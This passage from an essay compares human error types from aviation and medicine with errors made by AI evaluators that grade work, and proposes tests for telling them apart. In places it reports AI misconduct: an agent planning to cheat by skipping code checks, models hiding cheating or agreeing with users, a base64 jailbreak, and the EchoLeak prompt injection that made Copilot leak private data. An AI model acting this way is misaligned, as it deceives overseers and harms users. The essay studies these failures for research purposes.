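Alexander's own study used confidential reports that pilots sent to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. She reviewed 1,091 reports on commercial passenger flights between 1988 and 1996 and kept the 245 that described a specific crew error and how it was detected. Slips made up 20 per cent of the errors, lapses 41 per cent and mistakes 39 per cent.

Air traffic controllers detected more than half of the pilots' slips, more than half of their lapses and more than half of their mistakes. Pilots detected 14 per cent of their own slips, 26 per cent of their lapses and 19 per cent of their mistakes. Who detected the errors did not differ significantly between these types, but it did differ when Alexander sorted the errors by Rasmussen's levels. Pilots detected 12 of their own 24 knowledge-based errors, compared with 31 of 164 skill-based errors and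 3 of 29 rule-based errors.

These figures describe who detects errors that have lasted long enough to cause an incident. A pilot who sets the wrong altitude and corrects it two seconds later has no incident to report, so the figures may seem to contradict Reason's prediction only because they leave out such errors. Alexander infers from the small number of slips in the reports that pilots catch most slips before they cause trouble. This is plausible, but the reports can't confirm it, since the number would also be small if pilots rarely made slips.

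The high rate for knowledge-based errors may also reflect which errors Alexander counted as knowledge-based. In her example, a captain broke off a landing at very low altitude. He didn't know that the automatic thrust control disconnects in those conditions, so he left the engines at full thrust and the aircraft flew too fast. His error came more from lacking a fact about the aircraft than from reasoning badly about it. Errors caused by lacking a needed fact or concept are knowledge-bound, and they can occur at any of Rasmussen's levels. The captain's error soon produced an obvious sign, the excessive speed, but a reviewer who lacks a fact would rarely get such a sign.

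### More time for the same case

Researchers have tested whether doctors correct errors when they deliberately think again, as opposed to noticing an error in passing. They did so because of a popular theory of diagnostic error, which distinguishes System 1, fast thinking that recognises patterns, from System 2, slow analytical reasoning. According to the theory, most errors arise in System 1 and System 2 can correct them. Reason similarly describes people settling for a familiar rule before they reason a problem through. If the theory is right, doctors who slow down should make fewer errors.

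Earlier studies conflict on whether taking more time makes doctors more accurate, as Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad (2022) show in *Diagnostic Errors*. In a controlled trial, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues found that encouraging doctors to slow down was not enough to make them more accurate. Sherbino and colleagues had earlier compared doctors' accuracy on written cases with the time they took, and found no sign that slower diagnosis was better. But Mamede and colleagues once found a weak positive relationship between time and accuracy, and another group found that novices made more errors under severe time pressure.

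Comparisons of doctors' accuracy with the time they take are hard to interpret, because doctors spend longer on cases they find difficult. Even if extra time helped with every case, slow diagnoses could still be wrong more often than fast ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the time themselves.

Khan and colleagues asked 36 fourth-year trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery in Peshawar, Pakistan, to diagnose ten written cases. They randomly assigned half the trainees a 15-minute limit and the other half a 30-minute limit. The number of errors did not differ significantly (p = 0.74), and the group with more time did slightly worse. But trainees with the 30-minute limit spent an average of only 68 seconds on each case, compared with 52 seconds in the other group. They finished all ten cases in a little over 11 minutes, well within the shorter limit. Because the longer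 limit added only about 16 seconds of thought per case, rather than the 90 seconds it allowed, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of longer deliberation.

Training made a clearer difference. On another ten cases with the same time limit for everyone, 36 fourth-year trainees made significantly fewer errors than 36 first-year trainees (p = 0.002). In a further comparison, Khan and colleagues gave half of the senior trainees a checklist of possible diagnoses for each case. A checklist provides more than added deliberation, since it may include a disease the trainee had not thought of, but it had no significant effect (p = 0.56). With only 18 trainees in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

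### Reflecting on a first diagnosis

A doctor who has more time may use it to repeat her earlier reasoning. Structured reflection gives her specific steps to follow instead. She writes down her first diagnosis and some alternatives. For each one, she lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those she would expect if it were correct. She then ranks the diagnoses and makes her final choice. The procedure makes her look for what Reason calls countersigns to a familiar rule.

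Silvia Mamede and others have used this procedure against availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. A doctor who has just seen a patient with hepatitis may too readily diagnose hepatitis in the next patient with similar symptoms. If she knows how to tell the diseases apart, her error is much like a rule-based mistake in which recent use has strengthened the wrong rule. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) report in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* that reflecting on first diagnoses tended to counteract the bias among internal medicine residents in an experiment published in 2010.

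One worry is that reflection might help trainees but not experienced doctors, whose fast judgements are better and who might do worse if made to reason like beginners. In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* (Bass, Geddes and colleagues, 2013), nine kidney specialists with more than ten years of experience and six residents in the specialty each worked through ten cases based on real patients. They first gave a diagnosis from a short description of the main complaint, the patient's age and sex, and the setting. They then received the rest of the case and analysed it without a time limit. For half of the cases they used a procedure like structured reflection, and for the other half they were to draw a scheme of possible causes and work through it.

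The specialists' accuracy rose from 31.1 to 65.6 per cent, and the residents' from 40.0 to 70.0 per cent. Participants changed 35 per cent of their diagnoses, and 96 per cent of the changes went from wrong to right. Across 150 diagnoses, this comes to about 50 corrections and 2 new errors. Changing a diagnosis in this study was therefore much safer than suggested by the claim that doctors talk themselves out of good first impressions.

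However, participants received new information between the two diagnoses, and no group received it without instructions to analyse it. A doctor who correctly diagnoses a kidney disease after seeing the laboratory results may have needed only the results. Her first diagnosis was also a weak test of her judgement, since she had to give it before reading most of the case. The experiment shows that experienced doctors will abandon a first hypothesis when they analyse further evidence, but not how many of their errors they would have corrected by thinking harder about the original description.

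The errors that remained are more informative about deliberation. About a third of the final diagnoses were wrong, although participants had all the information they needed, as much time as they wanted and a procedure for using it. Bass and colleagues suspect that confirmation bias and other biases still affected the diagnoses. Some participants may also have lacked the knowledge to interpret the findings, but the experiment did not measure this.

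Residents did significantly better when they drew a scheme than when they listed evidence for and against each diagnosis. Specialists did about equally well with both instructions, but they didn't draw a scheme in 70 per cent of the cases where they were supposed to. Bass and colleagues suggest that residents are used to justifying each step to a supervisor, while specialists mostly recall similar patients and may no longer have the underlying rules ready. With only 15 participants, this explanation is a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that the same method of deliberation suits everyone.

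### Bias or missing knowledge?

Whether deliberation should help depends on why doctors get diagnoses wrong. Many writers blame biases, which a more careful doctor could overcome with what she already knows. Mamede and colleagues cite a retrospective study of 100 diagnostic errors in academic hospitals, which attributed only about 3 per cent of them to knowledge deficits. Its reviewers classified most of the rest as flaws in reasoning. In one case, a doctor diagnosed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because the patient had a high white blood cell count. The patient had a bone marrow disorder, and the count had been stable. The reviewers concluded that the doctor had given the count too much weight.

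Critics reply that biases are hard to identify after the fact, and that such studies probably underestimate missing knowledge. A reviewer who knows how the case ended also knows which finding mattered. If the doctor saw that finding and passed over it, the error looks to her like carelessness or a fixed idea, but the doctor may not have known what the finding meant. Mamede and colleagues make this point about the sepsis case. The case notes would look the same if the doctor had heard of the bone marrow disorder but didn't know that it could present this way.

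Retrospective studies disagree about why doctors make errors. Khan and colleagues cite Zwaan and others' review of patient records, which traced errors to insufficient knowledge. More such reviews would not settle the question, because each relies on a reviewer to reconstruct what a doctor knew at the time.

The effects of training are better evidence, because the two explanations predict different results. If biases cause most errors, teaching doctors to recognise biases should help, but if missing knowledge causes them, teaching doctors about diseases should help more. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, conclude that training in the reasoning process has had little or no effect on diagnostic performance whenever researchers measured it, while training in disease knowledge looks much more promising. They also point to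 research from the 1970s in which students and experienced doctors both formed a few hypotheses early and tested them, but the experienced doctors had better hypotheses. A doctor's performance on one case also did not predict her performance on another, even within a specialty, though we would expect it to if her success came from a general reasoning skill.

Schmidt and Mamede are parties to this dispute, and their own experiments are among the evidence. A course on biases may also fail because doctors don't apply it when they need it, in which case biases could still cause many errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of clinical reasoning with artificial intelligence, takes a middle position, holding that biases and knowledge deficits contribute comparably to diagnostic failure and that training against bias has had inconsistent benefits. It gives no figures for either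 share, and a division into shares may not make much sense because a single error can have both causes. For example, a doctor may make too much of a salient finding because she doesn't know the one that would correct it.

### Doctors with and without the relevant knowledge

Mamede and colleagues tested how knowledge and bias interact in an experiment with 62 internal medicine residents at a Rotterdam hospital. They presented the experiment's three parts as unrelated studies.

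1. To induce the bias, they randomly assigned each resident to one of two sets of cases, and asked how likely the suggested diagnosis was in each case. One set included viral hepatitis and inflammatory bowel disease, and the other a heart attack and a brain disorder caused by vitamin deficiency.
2. All residents then diagnosed the same eight new cases. Four resembled diseases from one set and four resembled diseases from the other, but the correct diagnosis was always something else. A patient with coeliac disease, for example, can look like one with inflammatory bowel disease.
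3. To measure knowledge, the researchers showed the residents 24 findings for each disease from the second part and gave them at most two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged to it. The score counted only findings that help to distinguish the disease from similar ones.

The researchers then divided the residents into a higher-knowledge and a lower-knowledge half, which had similar amounts of clinical experience. On the four cases that resembled diseases they had just seen, residents with more knowledge mistook a case for one of those diseases an average of 0.35 times, compared with 0.97 times for residents with less knowledge (difference 0.62, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.95). On the other four cases, which resembled diseases they had not just seen, the averages were 0.52 and 0.61, and the difference was not significant.

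This suggests that knowledge protected residents specifically against the bias, and did not just make them better at diagnosis in general. The evidence for the bias itself is weaker. Across all residents, the first part of the experiment did not significantly increase the number of such errors. Among those with less knowledge, the average rose from 0.61 to 0.97, but this increase narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The researchers also randomised only which cases the residents saw, not how much they knew, so residents with higher scores may have differed in other ways, such as ability or how seriously they took the task.

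An earlier experiment by the same group avoids this last problem because it changed what doctors knew. Mamede and colleagues taught doctors the features that distinguish similar diseases, and those who received the teaching were less susceptible to bias. The teaching may have improved their understanding of the diseases more generally, so the experiment doesn't prove that learning the distinguishing features was what reduced the bias.

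In the Rotterdam experiment, residents took slightly longer over a case if they had just seen a disease that resembled it, averaging 79 seconds compared with 76. Residents with more knowledge spent about the same time on these cases as those with less, so they did not avoid the bias by thinking longer. If anything, the less knowledgeable residents slowed down more, by about 5 seconds compared with 3. Mamede and colleagues think that both groups sensed a problem and struggled with it, but only the more knowledgeable residents knew enough to resolve it.

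On this account, deliberation helps a doctor who knows the distinguishing finding but has settled on a familiar diagnosis too soon. Rereading the case can remind her of the right disease, but it may not help a doctor who doesn't know that the finding matters. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the residents were told to be fast as well as accurate and nobody asked them to reflect. A few extra seconds are also not much deliberation. A direct test would ask half of each knowledge group to reflect and see whether reflection helped only those with the knowledge.

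Because the knowledge test had a two-second limit, a resident who needed twenty seconds to connect a finding with a disease would count as having less knowledge, although she had the fact in memory. The lower-knowledge half probably included both residents who recalled facts slowly and residents who had never learned them. More time would help only those who recalled them slowly.

A person may also hold a false belief instead of the right concept, which gives her little reason to think again. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, tried to separate false beliefs from gaps in knowledge by asking 30 physicians and 56 students how certain they were of each answer. Participants had to give the probability that a patient has a disease after a positive test. Suppose 5 in 10,000 people are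 infected, and a test detects 80 per cent of infections but gives a positive result for 2 per cent of healthy people. It will find 4 of the 5 infected people and wrongly flag about 200 of the 9,995 others, so only about 2 per cent of the people who test positive (4 of about 204) are infected.

People often wrongly answer 80 per cent because they confuse the share of infected people who test positive with the share of people testing positive who are infected. Someone who makes this error has all the figures but is following a bad rule. Rereading the question won't help unless it leads her to doubt the rule. Someone who has no idea how to combine the figures also gets the answer wrong, but she knows she is guessing.

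Hefter and colleagues scored each answer from −4, for a wrong answer given with complete certainty, to 4, for a right answer given with complete certainty. Physicians averaged −0.55 and students −0.83, which is not a significant difference. Specialists and senior physicians scored significantly higher than residents (−0.15 compared with −1.24). Hefter and colleagues interpret the negative averages as a sign of misconceptions. But most answers were wrong, so even slight confidence would make an average negative, and scores this close to zero may reflect guessing as much as firm false beliefs.

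People who did better on three puzzles with tempting wrong answers also scored higher on the medical questions. This fits the idea that a habit of questioning one's first answer helps, though both the puzzles and the medical questions also require some arithmetic. Hefter and colleagues did not ask anyone to reconsider an answer, so their results can't show how many of the confident errors a second attempt would have corrected.

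## Which of these distinctions carry over to an AI evaluator?

Reason's types describe how an error came about, but nobody can observe an AI evaluator's intentions, if it has any. A distinction between types is therefore useful only if the types differ in something a developer can observe, such as whether an error recurs when the evaluator marks the same script again, or disappears when the developer adds a missing fact to the prompt.

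### What could stand in for an intention?

The teacher who wrote 3 by a slip could say afterwards that she had meant 4. With an evaluator, a developer has to compare the verdict with something else, such as the instruction in the prompt, the reasoning the evaluator writes before its verdict, or the verdict it gives on most repeated runs.

Departures from the instruction are easy to spot, such as a mark of 5 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the instruction alone can't show whether a departure was a slip, a mistake or a violation. The instruction expresses the developer's intention, which the evaluator may have misunderstood. A teacher who misreads the marking scheme and carefully applies her misreading has made a mistake, not a slip, and an evaluator that misinterprets a rubric would depart from the instruction in the same way. A departure can also be planned. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*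 (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a test in which an OpenAI agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser, wrote out a strategy to cheat by skipping some of the checks on its code. This is closer to what Reason calls a violation. *OntoPret* (2025), a scheme based on Reason's types that helps machines interpret human behaviour, treats the difference between a slip and a deliberate violation as crucial to choosing a response.

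Comparing the verdict with the evaluator's own reasoning comes closer to Norman's idea of a slip. For example, an evaluator might write that all four steps of a proof are correct and then give 3 marks. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models into 17 types, one of which covers models that match their solution to the wrong option. But the comparison misses slips within the reasoning. If the evaluator miscopies k(k + 1) as k(k + 2), notes that this need not be even and takes off a mark, its verdict agrees with its reasoning. The comparison is also impossible when an evaluator returns only a score, and it assumes that the written reasoning led to the verdict.

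One way to identify an AI evaluator's slips is to run the same prompt many times and count departures from its usual verdict. Verdicts can vary because a language model usually picks each word partly at random. An evaluator that gives 4 marks in 19 runs out of 20 and 3 marks in the other has probably slipped once. However, slips in people are not simply random. Norman's capture errors happen because a habit is strong, and if the layout of a prompt draws an evaluator towards a habitual mark, it may give that mark on nearly every run. The majority verdict would then be the slip. The majority verdict can also be a mistake. If an evaluator rejects a valid proof in 14 runs out of 20, the six acceptances are not slips. The amount of variation also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. At the lowest temperature, an evaluator gives almost the same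 verdict every time, so by this definition it would make almost no slips, even if it judged no better.

The clearest case of a slip is therefore one where the written reasoning and most other runs both support 4 marks, but one run returns 3. A further test is whether the evaluator recognises the error when someone points it out. Slips should mostly be Eureka errors, which are obvious once someone mentions them. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, contrasts these with Cassandra errors, where spreadsheet teams often ignored a member who warned them.

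However, an evaluator may accept a correction only because it has learned to agree with people. Ezell and colleagues note that users may reward answers that are agreeable instead of correct, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to do this. A developer would therefore also have to suggest some false corrections, and check whether the evaluator accepts the real ones more often.

### Lapses, fatigue and interruption

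Many human lapses come from overloaded memory. Panko reclassified the errors in a set of spreadsheets by 82 people and found that 22 per cent were lapses and 19 per cent were slips. Many of the lapses occurred while people were reading a series of unit costs from the written requirements. An AI evaluator doesn't need to remember a rubric in this way, because the whole prompt remains available while it works, but it may still fail to use part of the prompt. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that some models recall facts better from the beginning and end of a long document than from the middle, and that more training on retrieval from long texts seems to help.

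In Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' classification of models' errors, leaving out a required element is the second most frequent type. The distinction between doing a step badly and leaving it out therefore still applies to an AI evaluator, even though forgetting may be the wrong explanation for the omission. If an evaluator keeps skipping one item of a rubric, a developer can move that item to the top and see whether this helps.

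Fatigue has no direct counterpart in an AI evaluator. Schneier and Sanders point out that casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, whereas machines don't tire. An evaluator that marks each script in a separate run starts every run in the same state, so a script's place in the order doesn't affect its mark. If the developer puts all the scripts into one prompt, however, the earlier marks become part of the text that the evaluator continues, and a series of 3s might make another 3 more likely, much as it did for the teacher. The cause would be the contents of the prompt rather than fatigue, and marking the scripts in separate runs would remove it.

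The closest equivalent to an interruption is an output limit that cuts off the evaluator's analysis before the last step. A model that resumes doesn't have to remember where it stopped, as a person would, because it can read everything it has written so far. If it has no way to resume, the fault is in the developer's setup, and calling it a lapse would draw attention away from the setting that needs changing.

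### Familiar and unfamiliar work

The division between rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes depends on whether the person has a rule for the problem. Panko notes that Rasmussen's scheme grew out of observing highly experienced electricians, and that it suits only people experienced enough to have built up many rules. A researcher can usually find out how long an electrician has worked and on what equipment, but often doesn't know what a language model's training data contained.

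A model's output sometimes reveals that a text was in its training data. Ezell and colleagues cite the *New York Times*'s discovery that one of OpenAI's models could reproduce many of its articles. But failure to reproduce a text doesn't show that the text was absent from the training data. Using work written after training ended doesn't ensure that the work is unfamiliar either, since a new proof may follow the same pattern as many older ones.

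A model may also be familiar with a problem in one form but not in another. Ezell and colleagues describe systems that refuse a malicious request in plain language but comply when it is written in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. Models may succeed at a task in English and fail at it in another language. A developer can measure these differences without seeing the training data, but if she defines "unfamiliar" as whatever the model gets wrong, unfamiliarity can no longer explain the errors.

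Rules are easier to define by behaviour. If an evaluator rejects every proof that consists of a few calculations, even when the calculations cover every case, it is in effect following the rule that examples prove nothing. To detect this, a developer needs pairs of proofs, one valid and one invalid, that both consist of a few calculations.

People's wrong answers can reveal such regularities. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) studied people's errors on ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another, then applies the same change to a new grid. It expressed people's answers as short programs and found that the errors were not idiosyncratic. In the largest category, about 45 per cent of errors, people chose the wrong attribute. In other cases, they correctly applied a rule that covered only some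 of the necessary steps.

However, ARC puzzles are meant to be new to the solver, so these people were probably working at Rasmussen's knowledge-based level much of the time. Their errors look rule-based because they had just worked out a wrong rule. Likewise, a regular pattern in an evaluator's errors shows that its verdicts depend on some feature of the work, but not whether it used a stored rule or worked one out during the task. The study also used free-form answers, which contain more information than a choice between options. A developer would need many more verdicts to find a pattern in the errors of an evaluator that only picks the better of two answers.

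### Knowledge-based or knowledge-bound?

The term "knowledge-based mistake" is especially misleading when the reviewer is a language model, because people often describe models by how much they know. The teacher's knowledge-based mistake over the dot drawing was a failure of reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge. Suppose another student uses a theorem that the teacher has never heard of, and she marks the step as unjustified. Her reasoning is sound given what she knows, but she lacks a fact, so this error is knowledge-bound.

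These errors can call for opposite remedies. The teacher with the dot drawing should think again, perhaps by drawing a small square and counting the dots. A list of theorems wouldn't help her, but the teacher who doesn't know the theorem needs one. If that teacher only thinks for longer, she may find more reasons to distrust the step and become surer of the wrong mark. For an AI evaluator, the choice is between more deliberation and new material in the prompt.

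Some studies of models' errors put rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes in one category. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) sorts wrong answers to competition mathematics problems into five categories, and its "conceptual" category covers any answer that lacks or misuses a required fact, formula or theorem. Its example is using the formula for a circle's area to find the circumference. This is a rule-based mistake, because the solver knows a formula but applies it where it doesn't fit. A solver who had never seen either formula would get the same label. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned only one label to each answer, so an answer with two faults was counted under only one of them.

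*From Explanation to Diagnosis* (Jin, Dass and Goel, 2026) separates these errors more carefully. Its taxonomy, designed for an AI tutor on a Georgia Tech course and based partly on Norman and Reason, matches each type of error with its own feedback. A student who makes an execution slip gets a short cue that leaves her plan alone, while one who lacks a concept gets an explanation of it. A student who has the concept but misunderstands what causes what gets a clarification of that link. The taxonomy covers students' errors, not the tutor's, but an evaluator's errors would need the same separation.

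A developer can test whether an error is knowledge-based by adding the relevant theorem to the prompt and running the evaluator again. If the verdict becomes correct, the evaluator probably lacked the theorem or failed to recall it. However, adding the theorem also draws attention to the step that uses it, which might correct an error of another type. A separate run with an irrelevant theorem about the same step would show how much the extra attention matters. Medical researchers can't use this kind of test to determine whether a doctor overlooked a finding or didn't understand it, because they can't return the doctor to her state before the diagnosis.

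The table sets out a possible test for each type of error. These tests are a proposal, not an established procedure.

| Type of error in people | Test in an AI evaluator | Does the distinction survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The written reasoning and most other runs support one verdict, but this run returns another | Mostly, though the test misses slips that recur on every run |
| Lapse | The evaluator skips an item of the rubric, and stops skipping it when the item moves or the prompt gets shorter | As a type of omission, but without the explanation by forgetting |
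| Rule-based mistake | A feature of the work produces the same verdict whether or not that verdict is right | Yes, but the test can't show that the rule was already stored |
| Knowledge-based mistake | The error persists when the prompt contains every necessary fact, and no single feature predicts it | Weakly, because the test only rules out other types |
| Knowledge-bound error (not one of Reason's types) | The verdict becomes correct when the prompt includes the missing fact, but not when it includes an irrelevant one | Yes, though a recall failure gives the same result |
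| Violation | The evaluator restates the instruction correctly and writes out a plan to depart from it | Only if the written reasoning reveals the plan |

An error can meet more than one of these tests. An evaluator that doesn't have a theorem may fall back on the rule that unexplained steps get no marks, as we would expect from Reason's account of people. Adding the theorem would correct the verdict, and so would a better rule, such as leaving a step ungraded when the evaluator can't check it. It would then be more useful to ask which problem is easier to fix than which one caused the error.

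### Expert, novice or neither?

There is little evidence that human experts tend to misapply rules, so there is little reason to expect this of an AI evaluator just because it has stored a similar range of facts and standard methods. An evaluator may also be less likely than a human novice to notice when it lacks knowledge.

Schneier and Sanders argue that AI systems make mistakes differently from people. Human errors tend to cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, so someone who makes one mistake in calculus is likely to make others, and to answer some calculus questions with "I don't know". In their view, language models' mistakes are spread more evenly over topics, and the models are just as confident when they are wrong. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats.

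If this is right, a developer can't check an AI evaluator the way a head teacher checks a new colleague, by looking at a few scripts on the hardest topic and trusting her with the rest. The evaluator's own doubts wouldn't reliably show which scripts need a second look either. But the essay gives no data for its claim about clustering, and models have changed a good deal since it was published in January 2025. Schneier and Sanders also concede that some odd behaviour in models has human parallels. Small changes in wording affect people's answers to opinion polls too, and a model that guesses a familiar place name when the correct one is more exotic may be acting like a person who gives the first answer that comes to mind.

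Some results suggest that models' errors are not so evenly spread. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sorted errors on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, mathematics and physics had similar mixes of error types, while health questions produced a disproportionate number of factual errors, more than history questions did. The type of error therefore varies with the topic, but this result doesn't show how often models err on each topic, which would be a more direct test.

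The contrast also assumes that human errors cluster strongly, but the research on doctors that Schmidt and Mamede reviewed gives reason to doubt this. A fair test would give people and AI evaluators the same sets of related items and measure how well an error on one item predicts an error on the next. Until someone does this, it seems safer not to assume that an AI evaluator will behave like either kind of human reviewer.

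### Hierarchical Error Correction

*Hierarchical Error Correction for Large Language Models* (Zhao and Liu, 2025) is the closest attempt to adapt Reason's types to language models. It studied models that assign specialised texts to categories, as in medical coding, which gives each clinical record a standard label. Their task is similar to an evaluator's because they read a text and return a verdict on it, though they were not marking other models' answers.

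Zhao and Liu cite Reason's skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based errors as a basis for their scheme, but replace them with three different layers. Knowledge-layer errors are factual inaccuracies and misconceptions about the field. Reasoning-layer errors are failures of logic and inference, and complexity-layer errors arise when the input is too complicated for the model to handle well. Slips and rule-based mistakes have no layer of their own. The two schemes also use "knowledge" differently, so Reason's knowledge-based mistakes would fall mainly in the reasoning layer.

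To reduce the errors, Zhao and Liu wrote prompts that supply the field's terms and concepts, set out explicit reasoning steps, and break up complicated documents. The table gives their error shares for four tasks and the models' accuracy before and after the prompts were introduced.

| Task | Knowledge | Reasoning | Complexity | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning medical transcripts to specialties | 58.4% | 39.6% | 2.0% | 64.7% → 75.9% |
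| Detecting political bias in news | 73.4% | 24.5% | 2.2% | 78.4% → 81.1% |
| Classifying EU legal documents | 36.6% | 62.6% | 0.9% | 83.8% → 94.8% |
| Choosing the correct holding of a legal case | 9.0% | 75.3% | 15.7% | 75.1% → 73.5% |
| Average | 44.4% | 50.5% | 5.2% | |

Zhao and Liu write in their method section that knowledge-layer errors dominate failures in specialised fields, but the figure they give, 58.4 per cent, comes from the medical task alone. Averaged over the four tasks, reasoning errors are slightly more common than knowledge errors, and they are the majority in both legal tasks. Zhao and Liu acknowledge later in the paper that the shares depend heavily on the field. The share of knowledge errors ranges from 9 to 73 per cent across only four tasks, so the averages are a poor guide to other tasks.

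A bigger problem is that Zhao and Liu do not say which people or models labelled the errors, and they report no figure for agreement between labellers. Agreement matters because the layers overlap. In the medical task, "specialty boundary confusion" is a knowledge error and accounts for 44.8 per cent of all errors, while "boundary judgment errors" are reasoning errors and account for 11.6 per cent. If a model assigns a knee operation to surgery when the answer is orthopaedics, either label might fit. Moving half of the boundary confusions to the reasoning layer would reduce the knowledge share from 58 to 36 per cent and raise the reasoning share from 40 to 62 per cent.

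Some of these errors may not involve missing knowledge. Zhao and Liu report that their treatment reduced specialty boundary confusion by 64.1 per cent. Elsewhere they give the same figure for a reduction in "surgery over-prediction", which they call a bias and also count as a knowledge error. A model that chooses surgery too often may not lack knowledge of the other specialties. Its error is more like that of a general practitioner who sees flu everywhere during an epidemic because they apply a strong rule where it doesn't fit.

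The accuracy figures don't help to validate the labels either. If the treatment worked mainly by supplying knowledge, the tasks with the largest share of knowledge errors should have improved most. Bias detection had the largest share but gained only 2.7 percentage points, while EU documents gained 11.0 with about half that share. Accuracy on legal cases fell slightly, though not significantly. The prompts added facts and reasoning steps together, so we can't tell from the overall gains which of them helped.

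### Errors in incidents with AI agents

Ezell and colleagues apply human error research to AI in a different way. Their framework for investigating incidents, in which an agent's use causes harm, draws on human-factors methods from fields such as aviation. In this framework, a chain of causes leads to an incident. System factors, such as training data or a badly written standing instruction, make a failure more likely. Contextual factors, such as misleading information on a web page, trigger it. The last causes in the chain are the agent's own "cognitive errors", which fall into four groups: observation, understanding, decision-making and the execution of actions.

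They stress that the categories describe observable flaws in what the agent does and do not assume human-like cognition. This avoids the difficulty about intention. When an evaluator gives the remainder proof no marks, the categories suggest different places where the error may have occurred. The evaluator may have overlooked the opening sentence about the four possible remainders, a failure of observation. It may have used that sentence without registering that four calculations were therefore enough, a failure of understanding. Or it may have acknowledged that they were enough and still chosen to give no marks, a failure of decision-making. If it decided on 4 marks and returned 0, the error was in execution and looks like a slip.

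The categories have the same limitation as the classes Kundel and colleagues used for radiologists' errors. A failure of understanding might come from a bad rule, faulty reasoning or a missing fact, so a developer who knows the category still can't tell whether more deliberation would help. But the framework has an advantage over Reason's types because it also directs attention to causes outside the evaluator. For example, if the program that passes on the student's proof leaves out the first line, the evaluator can't recover that line by thinking longer.

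Ezell and colleagues illustrate the framework with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private data. They could not tell from the public reports whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. An AI evaluator faces a similar risk when the work it grades contains a hidden request for full marks. Showing the evaluator more clearly where the student's text begins and ends might help it distinguish the request from the developer's instructions, but wouldn't help if it already makes the distinction and obeys the request anyway. An investigator can't tell from the verdict alone which of these happened.

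### Can finished work show how an error arose?

Panko doubts that a finished spreadsheet can show whether an error arose while someone was following a rule or reasoning from general knowledge. Rasmussen and a colleague sorted electricians' errors by watching them work, but most spreadsheet researchers see only the finished file. Panko thinks that assigning errors to these levels from the file alone would need a great deal of justification, if it is possible at all.

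Finished work also contains only the errors that nobody caught. In Allwood's study of students solving statistical problems, skipped steps were 9 per cent of the errors that students made but 29 per cent of those left at the end, because the students noticed none of them. A researcher who saw only the final answers would think skipping was about three times as common as it was.

Panko requires that different people using a taxonomy put the same errors in the same categories. He sets a goal of 90 per cent agreement, though 70 per cent may be enough for an exploratory study. His own taxonomy does much better, perhaps because it has only three categories: mechanical errors such as mistyping, errors of logic, and omissions. He and Halverson separately classified 209 errors and disagreed about only one kind, found in three spreadsheets, where people had added expenses to revenues instead of subtracting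 them. One researcher called this an error of logic and the other a mechanical error, and after discussion they settled on mechanical. They had disagreed about whether the error was a mistake or a slip, and the formula looks the same either way. Agreement shows that two people apply a category consistently, but they may both be wrong about what happened.

Most labels for language models' errors have weaker support. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that their labels are 92 per cent accurate, but this figure does not measure the same thing as Panko's goal. They showed another language model each error with its assigned label and a random alternative, and asked which fitted better. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the random label was often easy to reject. A model that can tell a miscalculation from an unjustified refusal may still be unable to tell faulty logic from incomplete reasoning.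 Their comparison with people is more reassuring, since the mix of errors their method found in GPT-4o's answers on MMLU-Pro was close to the mix human annotators had found. But two labellers can reach similar totals for each type of error while disagreeing about many individual answers.

Jin and colleagues label answer options using an instructor's notes on why a student might choose each wrong one. Two students who pick the same option therefore get the same diagnosis, even if one misread the question and the other lacks the concept. This is Panko's problem again, because the answer alone doesn't show how the student reached it.

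An AI evaluator that writes out its reasoning seems to offer a way round the problem. Its transcript looks like the record of a person thinking aloud, and a sentence such as "the student only checks four examples" would point to a misapplied rule. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues concentrated on tasks where models explain their answers, because a classification alone gives too little to analyse.

A transcript may not describe how the evaluator reached its verdict. Ezell and colleagues cite Turpin and others (2023) for the point that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match the reasoning behind its final output. They also cite Baker and others (2025), who found that penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating. Schneier and Sanders add that models can produce plausible but false explanations of their errors. People's accounts aren't fully reliable either,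 but Inglis and Alcock could compare what a mathematician said with her eye movements, and a transcript needs a similar check.

Rerunning the evaluator can test the explanation in its transcript. If the transcript gives the four calculations as the reason for the mark, a developer can rewrite the same argument in algebra, change nothing else and see whether the mark changes. If the evaluator still gives no marks, the calculations were probably not the reason. Each run starts afresh, so the evaluator can't remember its earlier verdict as a person would. The developer needs to run each version several times, because a single change of verdict may be chance. The developer also needs the model version, settings and prompt that produced the original error. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep these records so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

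## What does the taxonomy predict when an AI evaluator thinks for longer?

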